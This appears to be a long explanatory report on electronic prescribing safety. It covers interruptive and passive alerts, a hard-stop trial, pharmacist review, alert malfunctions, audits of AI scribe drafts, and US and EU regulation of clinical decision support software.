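A passive alert appears on the screen without interrupting the doctor. *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) compared passive alerts with interruptive ones in an experiment with 24 junior doctors. Each doctor completed 30 simulated prescribing tasks, and for each task the researchers randomly chose an interruptive alert, a passive alert or no alert.

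The odds of a prescribing error were 11.6 times as high without an alert as with an interruptive alert, and 3.2 times as high as with a passive one. At these ratios, if doctors made errors in half the tasks without alerts, they would make errors in about 24% of tasks with passive alerts and 8% with interruptive ones. The error rate with passive alerts was 3.6 times that with interruptive alerts (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

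The experiment is good evidence that an interruption gets a doctor's attention. It is weaker evidence that this would happen on a busy ward, because the doctors were using a prototype rather than a system whose false alarms they had been dismissing for years. The review by Bell and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because none of its 13 randomized trials set out to test a passive alert.

Interruptions also take time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large US health system whose hospitals had 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, which took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That averages just under five seconds per alert, which is enough to recognize and close a familiar warning but not to look up a kidney test and reconsider the dose.

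### The hard-stop trial

The best-known test of a hard stop involved the drug pair in the running example, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom, who led the trial in Philadelphia, called their interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals to a "nearly hard stop" or to the usual procedure, which involved a pharmacist. A clinician who met the nearly hard stop could still get both drugs for a patient. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the clinician had to call the pharmacy to do so.

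| | Nearly hard stop | Usual procedure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with delayed treatment identified | 4 | 0 |

At the rate seen under the usual procedure, clinicians would have dropped the drug after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the hard stop changed about 85 more orders. But it also delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others who needed the drug immediately, and the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it would be unethical.

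There was roughly one delay for every 21 additional orders changed. To decide whether that is worthwhile, a hospital would need to know how many bleeds the changes prevented, and 342 alerts are too few to show that. The trial's main measure doesn't answer the question either, since a doctor who gave up on a necessary drug to avoid the phone call would count as a success.

The two Philadelphia hospitals later chose a less restrictive design, in which ordering both drugs prompts a call from a pharmacist. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients. A hard stop makes more sense for an order that no patient should receive. If a hospital uses one for any other order, it needs someone who can lift the stop within minutes, including at night.

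### Boxes, fields and passwords

Pre-ticked boxes clearly influence what doctors order, so leaving a high-risk drug unticked by default should prevent some commission errors. But the evidence comes mostly from before-and-after studies of test ordering, and the subdural haematoma case suggests that a doctor can just as easily tick the box out of habit. With the box unticked, a doctor may also forget clot prevention for a patient who needs it. A safer design might leave both options blank and make the doctor choose between heparin and "no heparin because of bleeding risk".

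Having clinicians place an order and sign it in separate steps can help them catch errors. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for primary care doctors about high blood pressure in kidney disease, with a recommended order already ticked. Doctors who placed the ticked order signed it only about a third of the time, which suggests that many reconsidered. Some mistakes still got through. One doctor mistakenly ordered losartan 50 mg, a blood pressure drug the patient had never taken, and the patient asked about it after reading the visit summary. Patients had reported four of the eight orders that doctors later cancelled as errors. Letting patients read the plan adds a check that takes little effort, although a hospital can't count on every patient to notice mistakes.

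When clinicians must enter a patient's weight or an indication (the reason for the drug), the software can check the order against it. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues describe a tool that uses the indication and a stored formulary to recommend a dose for each patient. If the doctor enters "urinary infection", such a tool can rule out doses meant for other infections. They designed a randomized user test to compare the tool with current practice.

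Staff can fill in a required field with incorrect information. In *General practitioner and nurse practitioner attitudes towards electronic reminders in primary care*, clinicians worried that colleagues often did this, or changed how they worked to avoid having to make an entry. A doctor in a hurry might type 70 kg for a patient nobody has weighed. The software would then calculate a dose from that guess, and the dose would look more trustworthy than the guess itself. A hospital should therefore require only details that staff can obtain at that point and that the software will use.

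Some systems ask for a separate confirmation of a risky order. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* describes an English teaching hospital whose software has four levels of warning. The top level blocks the action, and the second requires the doctor to enter a password to proceed. Typing a password takes longer than clicking but requires no thought about the drug. A doctor who sees the prompt ten times a day will type it from habit. Asking her to re-enter the intended total dose would at least test whether the order matches what she meant. This suggestion is a judgment about design, and a hospital would do best to limit re-entry to a few drugs, such as chemotherapy, for which a mistake can be fatal.

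### Showing where a drafted order came from

If an AI scribe queues Bactrim when the doctor chose cephalexin, showing her own words beside the order would let her see the mistake in seconds. If the software copied the order from an earlier prescription, the screen should show that prescription and its date.

The source text has to be the original words, with a link to the audio, because a summary written by the same model could repeat the error. Even then, this safeguard can't reveal an omission, such as a missing instruction to stop ibuprofen. A list of every drug mentioned in the visit, including those with no resulting order, would make such omissions easier to spot.

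This design follows from a tentative finding that people use advice better when they can check it easily. A quotation could also make a draft look well supported to a doctor who doesn't read the quoted text. Developers could test whether quotations help or hinder review by planting errors in drafts and comparing how many errors doctors catch with and without the quotations.

### The pharmacist's check

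A pharmacist reviewing an order hasn't seen it before, didn't make the prescribing decision, and knows more about drugs than most prescribers. These are good reasons to expect the pharmacist to catch errors the prescriber missed, provided they have the time and information to look.

Pharmacists also receive alerts. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts in an Ambulatory Pharmacy* (2026) examined 93,010 alerts that pharmacists overrode in the records of 16,653 patients. The typical prescription review involved two overridden alerts, but one involved 89. For 89% of the overrides, the recorded reason was "clinician reviewed", which doesn't show what the pharmacist considered. Pharmacists wrote an explanation for only 1.2% of the overridden drug–drug alerts. Because the study covered only overrides, it can't show how many alerts pharmacists acted on.

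Hospital pharmacists report similar trouble. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) describes a survey by Omoto and colleagues in which more than 80% of hospitals had a second alert system for pharmacists. Respondents complained of too many alerts and of results that conflicted with their own judgment. Some used pharmacy software that wasn't linked to the EHR, so they had to retype data and couldn't check an order against everything the patient was taking.

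Fewer alerts may help here too. The *Modulators* review includes a hospital where pharmacists' acceptance of alerts rose from 4.9% to 15.6% after the hospital switched some off.

A better tool could also help, if pharmacists keep using their own judgment. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a study published in September 2026, a language model flagged 77 prescriptions for pharmacists to check. They accepted 66 of the warnings and rejected 11 as false alarms. Ten of the rejections were correct, and the other concerned the only inappropriate prescription that the pharmacists missed when working with the model. Five of the accepted warnings were for prescriptions that the study's experts had classed as appropriate, although the experts later changed their minds about three that the pharmacists had flagged. Only two pharmacists took part,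 so the result may not hold for less skilled or busier pharmacists.

### Two reviews of the same wrong record

Suppose software drafts 1,000 orders and 50 are wrong. The prescriber catches 60% of the wrong orders, or 30, and leaves 20. The pharmacist catches half of those, and 10 reach patients:

50 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 10

These rates are invented for illustration. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist can catch half of the errors *the prescriber missed*. Those may be harder to find than the average error, so we couldn't infer this from the pharmacist's success rate on all 50 wrong orders.

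Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong orders result from a drug missing from the patient's record, and both reviewers rely on that record. The prescriber catches the other 30, still 60% of the total. A pharmacist working alone would catch 25 of those 30, still half of the total. But the prescriber has already stopped all 30, so the pharmacist's review finds nothing and the 20 wrong orders reach patients.

Trusting the same tool also makes each reviewer less careful. If a green tick beside every draft lowers the prescriber's catch rate to 40%, and the pharmacist's to 30% of the errors the prescriber missed, 21 of 50 wrong orders get through.

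| | Separate information | Same wrong record | Same trusted tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong orders drafted | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stopped by the prescriber | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Stopped by the pharmacist | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Reaching patients | 10 | 20 | 21 |

The overlap is rarely complete, and a pharmacist who is good at finding the errors doctors miss could leave fewer than 10 uncaught. A hospital can find out only by planting or auditing errors and recording which ones each reviewer catches, because separate catch rates don't show whether the reviewers miss the same errors.

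Linking the pharmacy's software to the EHR therefore gives the pharmacist laboratory results and diagnoses, but also the same incomplete medication list. To find the missing warfarin, someone has to consult another source, such as the patient, the packets in her bag or the clinic that manages her clotting tests.

### What a reviewer needs

A meaningful review requires time as well as information that doesn't come from the draft. Reviewing 1,000 drafted orders for half a minute each takes more than eight hours, so a hospital that expects careful review has to schedule time for it or confine it to the riskiest orders. If the software is supposed to save time, the hospital should subtract the time spent on review from the time saved.

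The reviewer also has to know enough to judge the particular order. The Swiss pharmacologists could reduce 15.5 alerts per patient to 0.8 recommendations because they knew which laboratory results mattered. A new doctor looking at the same screen may recognize that 39 tablets is strange, but not that a plausible dose is too high for a patient with poor kidney function.

Finally, a reviewer who finds an error needs the power to stop the order. *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (2012) describes a hospital where senior doctors made the decisions and junior doctors typed most of the orders. The alerts went to the junior doctors, who nearly always ignored them and never raised them with the other doctors on the round. A more striking alert would still have gone to a junior doctor, so the hospital could instead show alerts to the senior doctor before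 the round or give junior doctors a routine way to hold an order.

Pharmacists can meet the same obstacle. In the Chinese prescription review study, doctors accepted 160 of the pharmacists' 220 objections and rejected 60. The accepted objections stopped 137 prescriptions and the rejected ones stopped 2, so 63% of all objections stopped a prescription. Some of the rejected objections may have been mistaken. But if the pharmacist in the example above raised ten correct objections and only 63% stopped the order, about 14 wrong orders would reach patients instead of 10.

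## How does a hospital find out that the software has gone wrong?

An alert can stop appearing for years before anyone notices. Clinicians who review an order usually assume that the hospital's alerts still work as they did when they were first switched on, and a doctor who gets no warning has no reason to think one is missing.

### An alert that failed for three years

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They define a malfunction as decision support that does not work as designed or expected, so a rule that correctly applies a bad severity rating does not count.

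One malfunction involved amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The hospital's outpatient EHR reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the EHR's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder to use the new code.

At first the reminders continued as normal, because patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and new patients would not have needed a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped the drug and patients with the new code took their place.

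In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the system, using this reminder as his example, when it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code changed. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 reminders were missing, or 29% of the expected number. Fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because one patient can trigger the reminder many times.

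The team then charted how often each of the EHR's 201 active alerts had appeared over time, and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values would meet them, so the software treated both conditions as false for every child. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working.

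The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the EHR recommended mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a server restart disrupted an outside service that listed which drugs prevent blood clots by acting on platelets. The service then listed none, so the EHR suggested aspirin for patients already taking it.

| Malfunction | Estimated effect | How long it lasted | How staff found it |
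|---|---:|---|---|
| Thyroid test reminder | 9,774 missing | Over 3 years | By chance |
| Lead test reminder | 176,708 missing | 850 days | From a chart of alerts |
| Upgrade error, all alerts | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users complained |
| Aspirin suggestion | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users complained |

Users complained almost immediately about extra alerts, but nobody reported the missing ones. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore tend to overlook the malfunctions that leave patients unprotected.

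Many hospitals rely on complaints from users. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. Only nine had found any through ongoing testing, and six through performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer.

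The four cases also came from an EHR the hospital had built itself. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organizations and EHR systems, including trouble with updated codes, upgrades and moving rules from one computing environment to another. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various organizations, some with false alerts and some with missing ones.

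### The Leapfrog test

A hospital can look for missing alerts by entering orders that should trigger them. In the United States, the best-known test of this kind comes from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026).

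The hospital receives profiles of 10 to 14 invented patients, with ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in the EHR its staff use every day. A prescriber then places dangerous orders for these patients and records any warning that appears. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* explains that the orders are based on real cases in which patients suffered serious harm or died. The score is the share of test orders that produced a correct alert, excluding orders that the system would not let the prescriber place. Each hospital gets a slightly different test, to make cheating harder.

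The average score rose slowly, from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *EHRs have slightly increased safety performance over the last decade*. Co and colleagues put recent scores at about 75%. At 75%, the software still fails to give a correct warning for a quarter of the dangerous test orders.

Leapfrog also publishes the share of hospitals that meet its standard, which is easy to confuse with the average score. To meet the standard, a hospital's prescribers must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders on the computer, and its system must flag at least 60% of the common, serious errors in the test, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026). A hospital can therefore meet the standard even if its system misses 40% of those errors. The share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New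 Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026).

Co and colleagues investigated why hospitals score so differently. They ran the 2018 test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same database averaged 65.7% that year, with scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of EHR explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so each hospital's own settings are the most likely cause. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, so they had an interest in showing that the product works well before hospitals change it. A hospital that switched on every alert would also bring back the ones it had switched off as false alarms.

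The scores differ greatly by type of error. In 2018, these hospitals flagged 96.6% of the orders for drugs the patient was allergic to and 78% of the dangerous interactions, but only 36.1% of the drugs that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis, such as heparin for a patient with bleeding around the brain.

A good score shows that a warning appears, but not that a busy doctor would heed it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?*, Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, said only that "hopefully" the systems also catch errors that could harm real patients. The test covers only inpatient orders, so it would not have included Boston's outpatient thyroid reminder. It is also annual, so if an alert breaks the week after a hospital passes, the next test could be almost a year away.

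### Watching the alerts between tests

Charts of how often each alert appears can fill some of that gap. Wright and colleagues fitted a trend to the counts for each of the four alerts, allowing for quieter weekends, and compared the expected counts with the actual ones. A hospital could do this every night and report any large difference to a pharmacist.

This works well for common alerts that stop suddenly. The slow decline of the thyroid reminder would be harder to spot, and so would the failure of a rare alert. If an alert appears twice a month on average, it will be absent in about one month in seven by chance. An alert that never worked has no normal level to fall from, and one that appears as often as usual but for the wrong patients shows no change on a chart.

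Reviewing overrides can reveal some of those wrong alerts. When the EHR starts suggesting aspirin for patients who already take it, the override rate for that alert should jump, and the reasons doctors enter for overriding it may explain why. But a missing alert produces no overrides, so this method can't detect one.

A direct test is more reliable for a hospital's most important alerts. Staff could keep a fictional patient on warfarin in the live system and order Bactrim for her every week. If no warning appears, they know that day that the alert has failed, even if doctors rarely prescribe the two drugs together.

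### Orders that clinicians take back

If a doctor orders 20 mg of a drug, cancels the order eight minutes later and immediately orders 40 mg for the same patient, the first dose was probably a mistake. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain how to search an EHR's activity log for this pattern, which they call retract-and-reorder. An order counts as a possible dose error if the clinician who placed it cancels it within 30 minutes and replaces it within another 10, changing only the dose.

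Not every such change is an error. A new laboratory result may have arrived, or the pharmacy may not stock the first strength. Adelman, in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures*, reports that his team phoned clinicians within six hours to ask what had happened. Reviewers judged that 76.7% of the dose changes, 85.2% of the route changes and 87.3% of the frequency changes were real errors.

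Spector and colleagues counted 20,153 dose changes in one year at a large New York health system, allowing slightly more time for the replacement order. If about three-quarters were errors, clinicians there corrected roughly 15,000 wrong doses that year.

Incident reports, which staff write voluntarily, reveal far fewer errors than searches of activity logs. Adelman cites a national database in which hospitals reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders a year, while studies that searched the logs found thousands. The reports are still useful because a nurse can describe a confusing screen or an injury that leaves no pattern in a log. But a fall in reports may only mean that staff are too busy to write them.

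Because there are so many events to count, a hospital can test whether a safeguard works. US federal guidance had recommended that EHRs display only one patient's record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. But in a randomized trial with 3,356 clinicians, those limited to one record made no fewer of these errors than those who could open four. Photographs may work better. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient event when a child's record had a photo, although the children with and without photos may have differed in other ways.

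The main weakness of retract-and-reorder is that it finds only errors that the clinician noticed. If a hospital introduces pre-filled orders and the count of retracted orders falls, doctors may be making fewer mistakes or catching fewer. The search described by Spector and colleagues also excludes orders that a computer created, so a hospital that wants to monitor an AI scribe must check how its EHR labels queued orders. If the doctor corrects a queued order before signing it, the search misses the error because no order was cancelled.

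Some EHRs have a "void" function for removing an order placed by mistake, which can capture errors that a colleague noticed. In *An Etiology for Medication Ordering Errors in CPOE Systems*, Abraham studied 1,074 voided drug orders at a 495-bed hospital over 16 months. Chart reviews confirmed 842 as errors, half of them duplicates of an existing order. In about 40% of the confirmed errors, someone other than the person who placed the order voided it.

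In 190 cases, the patient had already received at least one dose, though the reviewers found no harm. Voiding an order can therefore reveal errors that got past every check before the drug was given, but only if somebody later notices the error and voids the order instead of just stopping the drug. One advanced practice nurse admitted hurrying an order, knowing it could be deleted after the pharmacist's review.

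### How many AI drafts to audit

To find unnoticed errors, a hospital has to check drafts that drew no complaints. An auditor can take a random sample of an AI scribe's drafts and compare each one with the recording of the visit, the patient's chart and the version the doctor signed. The auditor needs the chart when, for example, the doctor says only "the same dose as before".

Finding no serious errors in a sample doesn't mean there are none. If a share *p* of all drafts contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of *n* drafts contains none is:

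(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in an audit of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an audit of 300 drafts finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of drafts.

| Drafts audited without a serious error | The true rate may still be about | Serious errors in 100,000 drafts | Audit time at 10 minutes each |
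|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 500 hours |

An audit of 300 drafts is large enough to detect a scribe as poor as the one in the Davis pilot, where physicians found serious errors in 5.3% of drafts. At that rate, the auditor would expect to find about 16 drafts with serious errors. But an audit of this size is too small to show that serious errors are rare.

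This calculation holds only if the auditor catches every serious error. If she catches only half, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean drafts doubles to about 2%. The sample also has to represent the hospital's work, since an auditor can learn little about a noisy emergency department from 300 drafts from a quiet skin clinic.

### Introducing a new tool

Before a hospital switches on a new alert or scribe, it should make one person responsible for it, such as a medication-safety pharmacist, and name a deputy. Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about malfunctions that safety leaders and software developers were unaware of. A doctor who sees something odd then knows whom to call, and the staff who manage drug codes know whom to warn before changing one.

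The owner can then test the tool on past records, including dangerous orders that pharmacists caught and ordinary ones that should pass. This is quick and puts no patient at risk, but old records may not match the current system. A test of the thyroid reminder on records from before November 2009 would have found no problem, because those records used the old code.

Silent running can expose such problems. The software processes live orders but displays nothing to clinicians, while the owner's team examines what it would have displayed. If pharmacists expect 60 alerts a day and the software produces 900, or none, they can find out why before doctors start using it. Scribe software can also run silently, with the auditor comparing its draft notes with the recordings while the doctor writes her own note without seeing the draft. Silent running can't show how doctors will respond to the software,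 including whether they will sign drafts that contain errors.

To learn that, the hospital has to launch the scribe for real users, preferably in one or two clinics where someone can audit the signed orders as well as the drafts. The hospital should decide before the launch what would make it stop. One rule might be to pause the scribe if two or more of the first 300 audited drafts contain a serious error. This rule would pause the scribe about 80% of the time if the true rate of serious errors were 1%, and about 4% of the time if it were 0.1%. A second rule could pause the scribe after any queued order for the wrong drug reaches a patient.

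The owner needs the authority to switch the tool off without waiting for a committee to meet. Staff also have to know that it is off, so that they don't rely on it.

The hospital needs to repeat these tests. Wright and colleagues recommend testing new and existing rules in the live system after any change to decision support and after major upgrades, since a change to one rule can break another. They also recommend that someone other than the rule's author do the testing. For a language model, the hospital should run the same test cases several times, because the answers can vary. An audit of 300 drafts from one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform, so the hospital also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes to the model or its instructions. Otherwise it won't know when to repeat the tests.

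A reliable record of every change makes failures much easier to trace. In Boston, staff were supposed to log each edit to a rule by hand, but that log showed no change to the lead reminder since 2006. A software fault had also made the automatic log unusable for tracing the change. The investigators had to restore old backup tapes to discover that someone had added the two conditions, and they never learned why.

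## Who answers in law for a wrong alert or a wrong plan?

In the United States, a hospital can switch on most interaction alerts and order sets without any regulator having tested them. In 2016 Congress took much of this software out of medical-device regulation, on the condition that clinicians can review its advice for themselves. If a patient then comes to harm, the clinician, the hospital, the software company or all three may have to pay under negligence law.

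### The four US criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made an exception for some decision support. FDA explains how it reads the exception in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. The exception covers software that meets all four of these criteria:

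1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

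An interaction alert for warfarin and Bactrim fits the exception easily because it uses the medication list and a drug database to warn a professional, who then decides. FDA (2026) lists interaction and allergy notifications as examples of software that is not a device, provided they also meet the fourth criterion. To meet that criterion, FDA wants the software to link to a trusted and current source, such as the drug's official label. It is less clear whether a hard stop, an alert that the prescriber can't dismiss, fits the exception. FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software that replaces or directs a professional's judgment, but it gives no example of a hard stop.

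FDA also lists order sets for a health care professional "to choose from", such as a list of tests and treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia. FDA does not discuss ticked boxes, but its wording fits a list of unticked boxes better than a set with one antibiotic already ticked.

For a prescription queued by an AI scribe, the answer depends on whether the doctor or the software chose the drug. If the doctor says "Bactrim twice a day" and the scribe writes it down, the software has not made a recommendation, and FDA gives no example of such a product. If the software proposes an antibiotic the doctor never named, it has made a recommendation, and all four criteria matter.

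The first two criteria are probably not an obstacle. FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device, but a scribe uses the words in a recording. FDA also counts what doctors and patients discuss when making a decision as medical information. The third criterion is harder to meet because the software offers one drug instead of a list.

The fourth may be the hardest to meet. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output note relevant facts about the patient and any missing information. One of its examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device because doctors can't see exactly which information it used, whether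 the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the advice. A language model that recommends Bactrim in a persuasive paragraph could fail for similar reasons.

### What changed in January 2026

Critics complained that FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software went beyond the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that they included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected one.

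The new guidance treats single recommendations more leniently. FDA still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific treatment instead of options. But it no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and software that produces a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, including possible medicines, which a clinician should review, revise and finalize.

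An article in National Law Review points out that FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Several antibiotics might be suitable for the woman on warfarin, so software that proposes only cephalexin may not meet that condition, even though it closely resembles the antibiotic example FDA uses to illustrate it.

FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. In 2022, it considered automation and time pressure when deciding whether software merely supported a professional's judgment. It now considers them when deciding whether the professional can review the advice independently.

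Lawyers disagree about what this means for urgent decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that FDA has retreated from the two factors and so widened the range of software that does not count as a device. Arnall Golden Gregory tells clients in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device. The National Law Review article points out that a reference to time-critical decisions remained under the third criterion, and suggests this was an oversight. FDA deleted such a reference in its correction of 29 January, which supports that reading.

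Arnall Golden Gregory's account fits the practical result better. Software has to meet every criterion, and FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the fourth, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The leniency for single recommendations doesn't cover such software either. FDA would apply that leniency to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not to one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental, which seems fair for urgent decisions but understates the change for software that recommends a single drug.

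### Does showing the basis lead to a real review?

The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for advice can judge it independently. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues casts doubt on this, because students who received wrong alerts seldom opened the drug reference and often erred even when they did. Whether seeing the basis helps probably depends on how quickly a busy clinician can find and understand the relevant fact.

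In one of FDA's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments counts as a device partly because it does not provide the full reports of the studies behind its ranking. A developer could meet this part of the criterion by adding the reports, but a doctor with ten minutes for the patient is unlikely to read them. FDA's other objection is more useful, because it asks for software that identifies the studies that best match the patient, which a doctor could check much faster.

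FDA advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant facts first, and says that some may need to test their design with users. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a product could meet it even if most doctors never opened the explanation.

FDA's guidance has a similar gap on time pressure. It excludes urgent tasks because people cannot review advice properly in a hurry, but routine prescribing can be hurried too. The guidance also does not require developers to test whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations when the software shows the basis for them on screen.

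### US certification loses two requirements

Federal certification used to fill some of the gap. Under ONC's voluntary programme, developers had to provide an AI "model card", a standard description of how a tool was designed and tested. They also had to test safety-related parts of the EHR with users and report the results. Doctors and hospitals need certified software for certain Medicare payments, and 99% of hospitals had it in 2024, according to The Legal 500.

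In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14, but it keeps the proposed cuts to AI transparency and also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule replaces the user-testing requirement with the developer's attestation that it followed the required design process. These changes take effect on 28 December.

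The rule also deletes a reference to interaction checking from the general criterion for decision support, but the separate criterion for interaction checks remains.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says ONC justifies the transparency cuts by citing the information's lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Developers also reported little engagement from most clinical users, according to National Law Review. ONC expects developers to spend their savings on new technology. The health department estimates total savings of more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

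The American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other commenters warned that hospitals would have to check the software's capabilities themselves, and that vendors might charge them extra for the lost functions. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these functions, and that separate prices would at least be visible.

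The evidence of low engagement came from developers, who bear the cost of the requirement. Even if that evidence is accurate, a model card could help the pharmacist or committee choosing a product, who has more time to read it than a doctor with a patient. But if ONC is right that clinicians ignore such information, FDA's reliance on it for independent review looks weaker. The argument also doesn't apply to user testing, which can expose a confusing screen even if no doctor reads the results.

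### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

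Awareness alone may achieve little, since the physicians in Pakistan scored lower when given flawed suggestions, even though they had been trained in AI. The requirement that reviewers have authority could matter more, and a hospital would struggle to meet it if its only reviewer were a junior doctor who could not stop a consultant's order.

Whether prescribing software counts as high-risk depends largely on medical device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. European rules generally require such an assessment for software that informs treatment decisions. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device. An interaction checker that the FDA does not regulate can therefore be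 a regulated device in Europe.

The AI Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules people wrote, so an ordinary interaction alert falls outside Article 14. A language model that checks prescriptions or recommends drugs would probably be covered. An AI scribe that only takes notes may not be a medical device at all, but it could become one if it begins to suggest treatment.

The duty does not yet apply. A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to another article in National Law Review. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL shows that the delay for regulated products is one year.

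The rules may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that a European Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices.

### The monitor that started too late

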